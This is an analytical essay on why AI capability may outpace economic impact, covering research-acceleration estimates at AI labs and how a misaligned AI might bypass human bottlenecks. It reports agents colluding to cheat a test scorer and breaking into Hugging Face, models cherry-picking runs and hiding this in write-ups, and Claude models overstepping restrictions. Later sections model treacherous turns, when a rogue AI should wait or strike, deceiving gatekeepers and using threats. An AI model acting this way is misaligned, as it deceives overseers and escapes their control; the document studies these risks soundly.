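How abrupt the change would be depends on the adoption lag. With σ at 0.5, the same 1.9-fold gain would mean growth of about 24% a year if companies fully adopted AI within three years, but about 2.2% a year if adoption took thirty. The slower rate is close to ordinary growth over the past century.

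## AI companies as their own first adopters

An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as it has trained it. The people who built the model are its first users. They work on code, data and experiments that run on the company's own computers, and they rarely need anyone else's consent. Before an insurer can use the same model to settle claims, a software company has to build a product, regulators may have to approve it, and the insurer's staff have to change how they work.

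Impact should follow capability most closely in AI research. Davidson argued this in 2023, although he thought aligned AI would spread slowly through the rest of the economy. He expected regulation to restrict AI research less, especially software research, and thought companies would have good reason to use their best systems there.

Impact in this sector also feeds back into capability, because faster research produces better models sooner. Davidson guessed that by the time AI could readily do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would have automated 20 to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research and made that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, this feedback shortened the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

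### Fast progress that outsiders barely notice

An AI company has to divide its limited chips between serving customers and improving its models. If it thinks its models can speed up its own research, it may give research priority over customers for a while. Capability could then rise a lot while the wider economy changes little. Davidson gave a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the world economy, which he equated with automating about 6% of cognitive tasks. He called this estimate especially shaky.

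We can put a number on the abrupt release that Davidson thought might follow. Suppose the company holds back new models for t years while improving them at p times the old rate. On the day of release, publicly available capability is ahead of its old trend by

p × t − t = (p − 1) × t years.

At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a model released after a year of secrecy would be one year ahead of trend. For that model to be ten years ahead, the company would have to improve its models eleven times as fast as before. Secrecy would produce a large discontinuity in what the public can use only if combined with a much greater speed-up than anyone has yet measured.

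The impact of such a release would also depend on how quickly customers adopted it. A programmer could switch to the new model the same day, but a hospital would only be starting to test it.

Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, describes the extreme case in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025). It calls this case a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid self-improvement and the world suddenly faces superintelligent agents. Governments and other institutions would still be much as they are today. On this path, the most useful preparations would be to automate safety research and perhaps to arrange a coordinated slowdown. Most other problems could wait for superintelligent AI to help with them.

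Forethought compares this with two other paths. In one, increasingly capable agents speed up many industries before an intelligence explosion begins, so people learn by trial and error how to handle them, though mass unemployment or new weapons could leave society in turmoil. In the other, AI first changes how people find information and make decisions together. Each path calls for different preparation, such as legal rules for agents in the first or ways to tell which AI advisers are trustworthy in the second.

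Forethought finds neither of the two main arguments for planning around the silent path very compelling. The first is that progress towards AGI may be too fast for other uses of AI to develop and spread beforehand. Forethought replies that today's systems already seem close to being able to transform some activities, that technologies rarely advance in large jumps, and that people can take up a product quickly once it is good enough. The second argument is that if few people outside the field are paying attention, those who prepare could have unusually large influence. Forethought replies that people can also have influence on the other paths, and that those preparing for the silent path often seem poorly placed to help on it. It suspects that the silent path gets too much attention because a world like our own plus AGI is easier to picture than a world that AI has already changed.

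Forethought still considers the silent path unusually dangerous, since people would face superintelligent AI without the tools that earlier changes might have given them. It suggests that speeding up other uses of AI, such as tools that help people coordinate, could make this path less likely.

So far, AI companies have not kept their models to themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models to many customers, partly to pay for chips and partly because a company that held back its models would lose business to rivals. But a gap can still open, for other reasons, between what a company has and what the public can see. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If Anthropic keeps using such models internally, the pause protects the public but also widens this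 gap.

### Agents in OpenAI's research teams

Adoption of coding agents inside OpenAI has been very fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the median researcher made only modest use of them at the start of the year but was using more than $600 worth a day, at the prices customers pay, by mid-August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report with the same main title, put the figure at $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users used as much as $23,000 worth a day. Until June, agents had worked fewer total hours than OpenAI's researchers. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

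OpenAI also reorganised some of its work within months. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell as agents got better at fixing such problems, and one team ended its sessions and used the time to improve its systems. At an insurer, a similar change might have to go through a committee and take a year.

These figures measure how much OpenAI uses AI, not how much faster it makes progress. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, for example, but researchers also had much more computing power than in 2025.

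OpenAI's estimates of how often agents succeed are more informative. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to read records of researchers' sessions with agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with unclear outcomes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the November results, which show how often agents finished without human help.

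| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

A doubling of the success rate can more than double the benefit. Suppose a researcher gives an agent ten tasks that would each take a person three hours, spends half an hour checking each result and redoes the failures. At the March rate, the work takes

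10 × 0.5 + 0.77 × 30 = 28.1 hours,

which saves only 1.9 of the original 30. At the October rate it takes 21.2 hours and saves 8.8, more than four times as much. If each check took an hour, the March agents would have cost the researcher time and the October agents would have saved some. Even in this sector, a gradual improvement in capability can have a fairly sudden effect on how people work.

The example treats a failed attempt as worthless, but researchers often steer an agent back on course. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. The percentages also depend on which tasks researchers choose to give agents. If they assign harder problems as the agents improve, the success rate will understate the progress.

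### Google and Anthropic disagree about the speed-up

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives some of the evidence. AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

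AI may have contributed to progress even if the trend stayed steady. If researchers find the easiest improvements first, they need more effort each year to keep up the same pace, and AI may have supplied that extra effort. Jones and Tonetti make a similar argument about the US economy, attributing most productivity growth since 1950 to automation even though growth did not accelerate. Google's finding is good evidence against a feedback loop that had already taken off by October, but weaker evidence about what would have happened without AI.

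The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu meant that AI helps researchers design, tune and debug its successors, and that he did not say the process runs on its own.

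Both statements can be true. AI may have become more useful after Google collected the data for its report, or it may have helped with each model without changing the overall trend. Four releases in five weeks are not strong evidence of faster progress, because the models trade off speed and depth differently and a company can choose when to release them. Kavukcuoglu's remark is no substitute for a measurement, but it is a reason to look closely at Google's next one.

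METR's assessment of Anthropic points more clearly towards a speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. On Anthropic's own version of a broad capability index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

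METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software as of May. But AI also writes most of Google's production code, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research.

### Inventing a training method

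Research also requires new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether AI could come up with one by itself. Epoch AI chose a recent method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the paper on this method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors (the chips used to train AI) and no internet access. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

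Neither Sol's technique nor Fable 5's came close to the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training considerably. After Epoch AI accounted for the slowdown and excluded gains that did not come from a real improvement, 15% remained, and Sol seemed to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

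Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and picked the good ones, although they had noted in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. This can make a useless method look good. If a method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value. Sol left the repeated runs out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing, so the researchers had to check everything.

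Newer models did better, partly because they already had the answer. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by using part of the human method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several experiments gave poor results, so implementing a known idea was evidently still hard. However, the test covers only one invention, and some human researchers given the same budget would also fail to match a particular successful paper.

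A study by Kirgis and colleagues, which MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises, had a similar result. Agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers and had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on them. They completed all the engineering without help, but the original researchers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents misjudged what would be good enough to publish, were poor at abandoning a bad approach and responded unimaginatively when the research design turned out to be flawed.

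These results fit OpenAI's claim to have an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Most of what Epoch AI and Kirgis et al. tested falls between these two levels of ability.

### Experiments, judgement and checking

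A researcher with a hundred ideas still has to find out which ones work, and testing them takes computing power. Cotra uses METR's estimate to work out how much AI would have to speed up the researchers themselves if it were to double overall progress. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so their growth rates add. Call the old rates c for compute and s for software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the new rate for software, s′, has to satisfy

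s′ + c = 2(s + c), so s′ = 2s + c.

Software progress must become three times as fast if software and compute used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if software contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

The next step concerns how software progress depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes they matter equally and multiply together:

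software progress ∝ √(research work × experimental compute).

If experimental compute stays on its old path, tripling software progress takes nine times as much research work, and doubling it takes four times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. Cotra compares this with researchers living through ten days for every day outside, and notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

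The square-root formula assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution, equals 1. At σ = 0.5, as in the example of insurance claims and kitchen repairs, even unlimited research work could only double the speed of software progress. That would be too little to double overall progress, even if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, because software progress would still have to be 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast. So if METR is right about Anthropic, either the company had more computing power for experiments than Cotra's calculation assumes, or researchers can make up for scarce experiments more easily than σ = 0.5 implies, perhaps by having AI pick out the most promising ideas or test them on smaller models.

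Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. OpenAI is more cautious and expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time. It also thinks computing power may become a tighter limit as others ease. Companies cannot remove this limit just by spending more. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said in January that shortages of parts such as high-bandwidth memory were limiting how fast AI could grow.

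Human judgement is scarce in a different way. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, decide which results to pursue and choose whether to scale up a system. When OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, high-level planning was still a tiny share in August, even though every category had grown since January. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* likewise describes people as setting priorities and judging results across the industry, and gives reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up. People keep these decisions partly because agents lack the capability, as the rejected papers show, and partly by choice, since a company could let an agent decide which experiment to run next before the agent was good at it.

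If agents produce ten times as many results but some are inflated, people must read them all or spend more computing power repeating the experiments, so the need for checking tightens the two other limits. Better AI could reduce this work by making fewer errors or by checking other agents' results. AI checking would save time only if the checker were more trustworthy than the agents in Epoch AI's test.

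### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Even if impact naturally follows capability closely in AI research, a company can deliberately delay it. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In the terms used for other sectors, this is a self-imposed permission limit.

The direct cost in time is small, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new one would make research r times as fast as the old one does, the wait sets progress back by

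14 × (1 − 1/r) days.

A model that speeds up research by a fifth would delay Anthropic by 2.3 days, and one that doubles its speed would delay it by seven. The delay usefully grows with the size of the improvement, but it can never exceed 14 days per model. With four new models a year that each add a fifth, the total would be a little over nine days.

The wait is therefore more valuable as time for testing than as a way to slow development. Staff could look for dangerous behaviour before the model starts writing code and producing data for its successor, and stop if they found any. Digital work is faster to test. Utah's prescribing pilot would need years to collect the 30,000 cases that could rule out all but very rare errors, whereas a company with enough chips can run that many short tasks in two weeks. But short tests may miss faults that appear only in long research projects, and METR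 needed eleven weeks at Anthropic just to estimate how much research had accelerated.

The wait could also help measure AI's contribution. Anthropic could compare its researchers' progress during the two weeks with their progress after they switch to the new model. One comparison would be very noisy, since many experiments last longer than two weeks, but a dozen might show something.

How much a delay slows researchers depends on what they do in the meantime. OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model on 7 August. In the following week, the computing power that its reinforcement-learning teams used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but they made up for about 85% of the fall by using more for other models. Work on other models is not a perfect substitute, but it can keep chips in use when one model is restricted. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, modelled a larger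 step that Amodei announced at the same time, a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The 14-day rule covers capabilities research, which is hard to separate from other work. An agent that repairs shared training code for a safety team also helps the people building the next model. The rule also does not bind Anthropic's competitors, who can use a new model on the first day and may gain a small advantage each time. Anthropic could drop the wait for that reason, and it would be most tempted to do so when it expected a new model to speed up research the most.

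## Which bottlenecks a misaligned or autonomous AI could bypass

Most delays between capability and impact depend on an AI doing nothing until somebody decides to use it. For example, Anthropic can make its researchers wait 14 days before they use a new model, but the wait protects nobody if the model acts on its own in the meantime.

In 2023 Davidson expected the impact of aligned AGI to lag behind its capability. He thought the impact of misaligned AGI could instead rise very suddenly, when the AIs first realised collectively that they could disempower humanity and tried to do so. Regulation, caution and slow decisions would limit what AI did until that attempt, when the AIs would override those decisions by force.

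The jump in impact could be large because a lot of capability might be unused. Davidson expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. If AI could do 85% of these tasks but people had handed over only 20%, most of its abilities would not yet have affected the economy.

The claim is about who holds power. A takeover would cause a discontinuity in politics and security, but it would not speed up ordinary work such as kitchen repairs, and economic output might well collapse.

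Davidson's conclusion depends on several premises:

- The AIs' aims conflict with people's so sharply that the AIs would gain by taking control.
- They can defeat whatever people do in response, and they judge this correctly.
- Enough of them act together.
- Until then, people's decisions were the main thing that limited AI's impact.
- Other limits, such as missing facts and a shortage of machines, do not slow the AIs much.

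An AI could bypass bottlenecks if it both pursues aims of its own and can act on them without approval. Misalignment alone does not let it bypass any. A drafting tool that is biased towards refusing insurance claims is misaligned, but a claims handler still has to send the letter. An autonomous system that acts only with approval can bypass few, because an agent that settles claims overnight with its owner's approval stops when the owner withdraws that approval.

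### One AI in three positions

Suppose the same AI model, with the same capabilities, is in one of three positions. As a tool, it must be bought by insurers before they can use it. As an AI-run business, it operates a licensed insurer for its human owners and obeys the law. As a rogue system, it works inside an insurer but uses the firm's computers, money and records for its own aims, against its owners' orders.

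| Limit | Tool | AI-run business | Rogue system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Binds | Weakens, though the business needs a licence | Disappears, except where somebody can enforce a refusal |
| Reorganisation | Binds | Mostly disappears inside the firm | Mostly disappears, though secrecy makes coordination harder |
| Knowledge | Binds | Weakens, because one firm pools what it learns | Weakens for some tasks, but binds for how people would respond |
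| Physical limits | Bind | Bind, though the firm can buy and hire | Bind, and tighten if suppliers refuse to deal with it |

The tool needs approval from nearly everyone in the chain between developer and customer. The AI-run insurer avoids most of these approvals by competing with older companies, but it still needs a licence, and its owners are responsible for its mistakes.

A rogue system doesn't ask for permission, so withholding permission stops it only if something enforces the refusal. Suppose the law requires a claims handler to approve every insurance payment, but the software will pay without approval. The law then stops only systems that obey it. If the insurer's bank phones an employee before releasing the money, the rogue system has to persuade or deceive that employee. Regulators also designed most of their penalties for companies, and a system acting in secret has no owner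 to fine or licence to revoke.

People may give a system the permissions it needs, so it might not have to bypass this bottleneck. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) predicts that the economic and strategic benefits of advanced AI will encourage people to use it in higher-stakes settings and with wider permissions. They may misjudge the system, accept more risk for more usefulness, or feel that they have to keep up with competitors. For example, an insurer might let an agent pay claims of up to $1,000 and later raise the limit to $100,000 because its rivals have done so. If the agent's aims turned out to differ from the insurer's, the agent would already have the authority to do a lot of damage.

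Autonomy weakens reorganisation limits more than any other kind. The AI-run insurer has no old procedures to change, but it still has to fit in with repair firms and courts. The rogue system can exploit other people's organisations as they are, without retraining staff or winning customers, but it has to coordinate its own copies without its owners noticing.

Reorganisation also slows the people who would have to stop the AI, and which side is slower matters more than how slow either side is. In October 2026, cybersecurity experts warned that slow decisions inside Japanese organisations were letting the damage from attacks spread, according to News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses*. If a company needs one day to detect an intrusion and five days to get its managers to agree to shut down the affected systems, instant detection would shorten its response only from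 six days to five.

Some limits on knowledge exist because people have to convince each other, as when officials want evidence that an AI prescribes drugs safely. A system that needs nobody's approval can act on weaker evidence, and one that does not care about patients can ignore the ethical limits on experiments. But such a system still has to learn facts about the world. For a takeover, the most important unknown is how governments, companies and other AI systems would respond. The rogue system could not test this at full scale in secret, and a failed small attempt would warn everyone.

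Physical limits apply in all three positions. The AI-run business can at least buy chips, rent data centres and hire builders. The rogue system could take over existing machines instead of waiting years for new power stations and chip factories. But this would not increase the total number of machines, and their owners could disconnect them.

### Why harm can need fewer steps than production

An AI may need to get past far fewer obstacles to do serious damage than to make an economy much more productive. Jones argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because damage to a single link can cause great harm. His example is a person who misuses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost when a seal failed, even though the rest of the shuttle worked. In slides from February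 2026, Jones adds the examples of supply chains that broke down during Covid-19 and chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML.

The production function used for weak links shows how large the asymmetry can be. Suppose an economy has ten tasks, each with a tenth of total income. If the amount of one task is multiplied by x and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5, output becomes

Y = 1 / (0.9 + 0.1/x).

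The table gives the resulting change in output, and also the change at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti used in March.

| What happens to one task | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes unlimited | +11% | +5% |
| It doubles | +5% | +4% |
| It halves | −9% | −14% |
| It falls to a tenth | −47% | −74% |
| It stops | −100% | −100% |

A lower σ makes the gains smaller and the losses larger. Anyone who uses a low σ to argue that AI will raise output slowly should also expect an attack on one essential task to cause a large loss of output.

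The formula exaggerates the damage from a short interruption. Companies have stocks and spare parts, and they improvise. Even if output did fall by 47%, a two-week interruption would cost

0.47 × 2 / 52 ≈ 1.8%

of a year's output. That would be a severe shock, but people could recover from it.

The asymmetry is one of the less common arguments about AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' opinions on AI risk into chains of reasoning, found it in the reasoning of only one speaker on the pessimistic side, while ten speakers argued that self-improving AI would escape human control.

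An attack also has weak links of its own. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models the expected harm from attacks in a year as

expected harm = N × P × H,

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, and H is the average harm from a success. If an attack has k stages that must all work,

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where each p is the chance that a stage succeeds once the earlier ones have. With six stages at 80% each, P is 26%. If AI raises every stage to 95%, P rises to 74%. But if AI makes five stages certain and leaves the sixth at 5%, P is only 5%. One hard stage can therefore protect the victims, just as one scarce task can hold down output. The protection is weaker if there is more than one way through the hard stage. Two independent routes that each work half the time give a 75% chance that at least one works.

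AI can also increase harm by making attempts cheap. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The unreliability that delays useful AI is much less of an obstacle to harmful AI, unless failed attempts are expensive or give the attacker away. No insurer could use a claims agent that failed 999 times out of 1,000, but an attacker might accept that failure rate.

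Production stops if any one link fails, so a system could do damage by breaking just one. Staying in control is more like production, because a system that took over would have to keep data centres, power stations and repair crews working. Jones's argument is therefore good support for the possibility of sudden harm, but much weaker support for the takeover Davidson described.

It also means that slow growth may give people less time to prepare than it appears to. Princeton's (2026) summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti suggests that the 75-year delay before explosive growth may give humanity time to deal with AI's existential risks. That may be true of risks that arise only once AI runs most of the economy, but it is not true of risks that require only one broken link.

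### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers took software that security teams had built to test their own defences and combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The resulting systems are faster, more thorough and cheaper than people working without such tools, and they learn from failures immediately.

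The figures from Japan are striking. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the website Nippon.com, reports that the country's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports of data breaches a month from April to June, but 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for the whole of September. The daily rate therefore rose from

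303 / 30 ≈ 10 to 830 / 16 ≈ 52,

a fivefold increase from one month to the next.

Nippon.com's staff think AI helped with many of these breaches, but give no count. They add that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies, so attacks may have risen less than reports. However, Xinhua notes that the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms. The regulator had never published preliminary figures like these before, so it is hard to estimate how many years of change at the earlier rate the jump equals.

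If AI did cause much of the rise, its impact grew suddenly without an equally sudden jump in capability. The NCSC said attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and their AI agents were using tools that a typical attacker could already get. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, attributed the growing threat to attackers' ability to find, at scale, weaknesses that organisations had previously tolerated.

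AI capability is also rising. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models recently solved the hardest hacking test the UK AI Security Institute has built, and that the test contained no planted flaw. On 1 December, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". Its post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), applies the warning to all organisations. But this result probably does not explain the autumn's attacks, since many of the attackers relied on cheap open models.

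The attacks show how much faster AI can have an impact when people use it without the consent of those affected. The attackers needed no licence, no contract with the victims and no proof that their tools were reliable. However, the attacks were misuse by people and are not evidence that the AI had aims of its own.

They are not evidence of lasting power either. The NCSC finds the tools noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may be stealthier. It also believes good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The difficulty is getting organisations to adopt that practice in time. Martin reports that David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technologists, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

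### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills on a set of exercises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found when they examined the agents' behaviour.

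From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. More than 50 posted within a few hours of the first message. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the rest.

The agents' behaviour bears on Davidson's premise that AIs would act together. OpenAI had put them in separate environments, but they still divided up work, and some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. They weren't slowed much by needing permission or having to reorganise, whereas a human organisation would have struggled to bring 700 people into a new project in a week.

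However, the agents mainly aimed to do well on a test. According to Greenblatt, they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, though many tried to make their cheating look legitimate to the scorer. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Some agents wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, which would be useful for gaining power as well as for cheating, but the investigators describe no plan by the agents to keep operating after the tests.

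OpenAI could switch off the computers running its tests, but that advantage helps only when somebody notices a problem. By OpenAI's later account, agents in training had communicated in this way from May, and its infrastructure remained compromised after 13 July. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in, so it does not show how hard the agents would have been to stop if they had been trying to escape.

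### Unintended actions by Claude

Anthropic disclosed its own cybersecurity incidents on 30 July. An assessment it published in September described Claude's actions as misaligned but narrow. The models never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents or hide its actions.

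In a follow-up test, researchers edited the record of an incident to include stronger signs that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking, even though it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. Mistaking the real world for an exercise therefore cannot fully explain its behavior.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, or got past limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents.

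IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department it might have information about a homicide. Police let anyone submit a tip because they want the public's help, and they rely on most people not to invent evidence. Many other institutions also rely on people being honest, so an AI can affect them without defeating any technical barrier.

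After these cases, Anthropic restricted some types of internet access for models in testing, and the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems. The cases show that a model can act without consent, but not that it could keep its access once people decided to remove it.

### What a rogue system would lose

An AI that broke with its owners would give up much of what makes an AI-run business powerful. The business can sue a builder who takes its money and does no work, but the rogue system has no court to turn to. A bank can freeze its funds. Anyone who knowingly helps it may go to prison, so it would have to pay its helpers more or hide from them whom they were working for. Secrecy also becomes harder as an operation grows. If each human helper has a 2% chance of exposing the system in a year, 100 helpers have a combined chance of

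1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

A rogue system would also face opponents who adapt. A shortage of builders doesn't get worse because an insurer is trying to overcome it. But after an attack, companies repair the weakness, cut connections and search for other intruders, often with AI of their own. Suppose defenders shut down a third of the system's copies every week. The remaining two thirds would have to grow by half each week just to keep the total steady. If they grew by only 20%, the total would be multiplied by

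2/3 × 1.2 = 0.8

each week, and after ten weeks about 11% would remain. The outcome depends on who is faster, and defenders have the advantage that they control most of the machines.

Every copy also needs a chip to run on, and the chip needs electricity, cooling and eventually replacement. People currently do most of this work, so the system would depend on technicians, grid operators and parts suppliers, and on chip factories that rely on ASML's machines. Jones's asymmetry would put the system at a disadvantage, because it would have to keep all these links working to stay in power, while its opponents might need to break only one.

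The strongest answer to this is that the system could use threats. If it could shut down something essential, people might keep its data centres running to prevent that. It would then have some control without having to run an economy. But its opponents would have strong reasons to replace whatever it threatened and to look for a way to disable the system before it could act. A threat might give it weeks or months, which would be enough only if it could use the time to become less dependent on people.

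### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that controlling AI systems without aligning them "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and requires no scientific breakthroughs. Without knowing an agent's aims, a developer can still restrict its access, record its actions and require a person's approval for dangerous steps.

They keep this argument separate from their argument that AI will spread slowly through the economy. Someone could accept that insurers and hospitals will adopt AI slowly and still think developers will fail to control it, or could expect fast adoption and think control is easy. Evidence that insurers take years to adopt a tool is therefore not evidence that a rogue system would be slow.

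The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were taking a test, and Anthropic's cases also came from evaluations and internal use. These events are hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They could reply that a developer who gives an agent tools and a route to the internet has in effect deployed it. That is reasonable, but it means that some risks can arise before customers, regulators or insurers get any say, and the long process of getting AI from laboratory to customer cannot protect people from those risks.

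It is less clear whether the incidents also show that control is hard. If OpenAI and Anthropic neglected precautions they already knew how to take, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that control requires no breakthrough. But both companies have strong reasons to contain their agents, and neither fully contained them. At the least, a method that is easy in principle can be hard to apply to thousands of agents at once, when each restriction makes them less useful.

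### A system that waits until it could win

The incidents people notice may be a poor guide to how a system that waits before misbehaving would act. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes "treacherous turns", in which a system appears aligned during training and reveals other priorities once it is deployed and capable enough. Such a system would obey every permission limit until disobedience was likely to succeed. Controls that had worked for years might then fail when they were most needed.

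Suppose a system has a 10% chance of winning if it acts today, its chance rises by five percentage points a year, and its developer would delete it after a failed attempt. If it could count on surviving unchanged, it would do better to wait. Waiting 14 years would raise its chance to 80%, and during that time people would see only obedient behavior.

But developers replace their models every few months. If the system has only an even chance of surviving another year with its aims intact, waiting for next year's 15% is worth

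0.5 × 15% = 7.5%,

which is less than the 10% it has now. It would then have reason to act early, when it would probably fail. Waiting becomes attractive again if the system expects its successors to share its aims, since it would lose little by being replaced.

A misaligned AI could behave well while it waits for a more important opportunity, and the clumsy systems of 2026 don't rule this out. The agents at OpenAI gave themselves away for a better test score, which suggests that they were not waiting for one. But a system that was waiting would not give itself away like this, so good behaviour alone is weak evidence that a system isn't waiting.

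A misaligned AI could also face fewer physical limits if it waited, because people may build what it needs. At present, an AI that took over would still depend on human technicians. If companies later adopt robots that can maintain data centres, run power stations and make more robots, people could willingly give a misaligned AI control of them. The AI might operate as a lawful business for years before turning against its owners.

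The speed of ordinary adoption therefore matters even for misaligned AI. If regulators, firms and a shortage of robots keep people in charge of essential physical work for decades, they also delay the point at which an AI could manage without people. That delay gives much less protection against an AI that only needs to do damage, or one that does not care whether it survives.

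## Warning signs and policy when capability and impact come apart

Economic growth, which governments watch closely, may not give early warning of dangerous AI. An AI that can act without anyone adopting it could do great harm while growth stayed near its trend. Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020) that the date to worry about is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thought this could come years before AI speeds up the world economy.

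### Why growth could be a late warning

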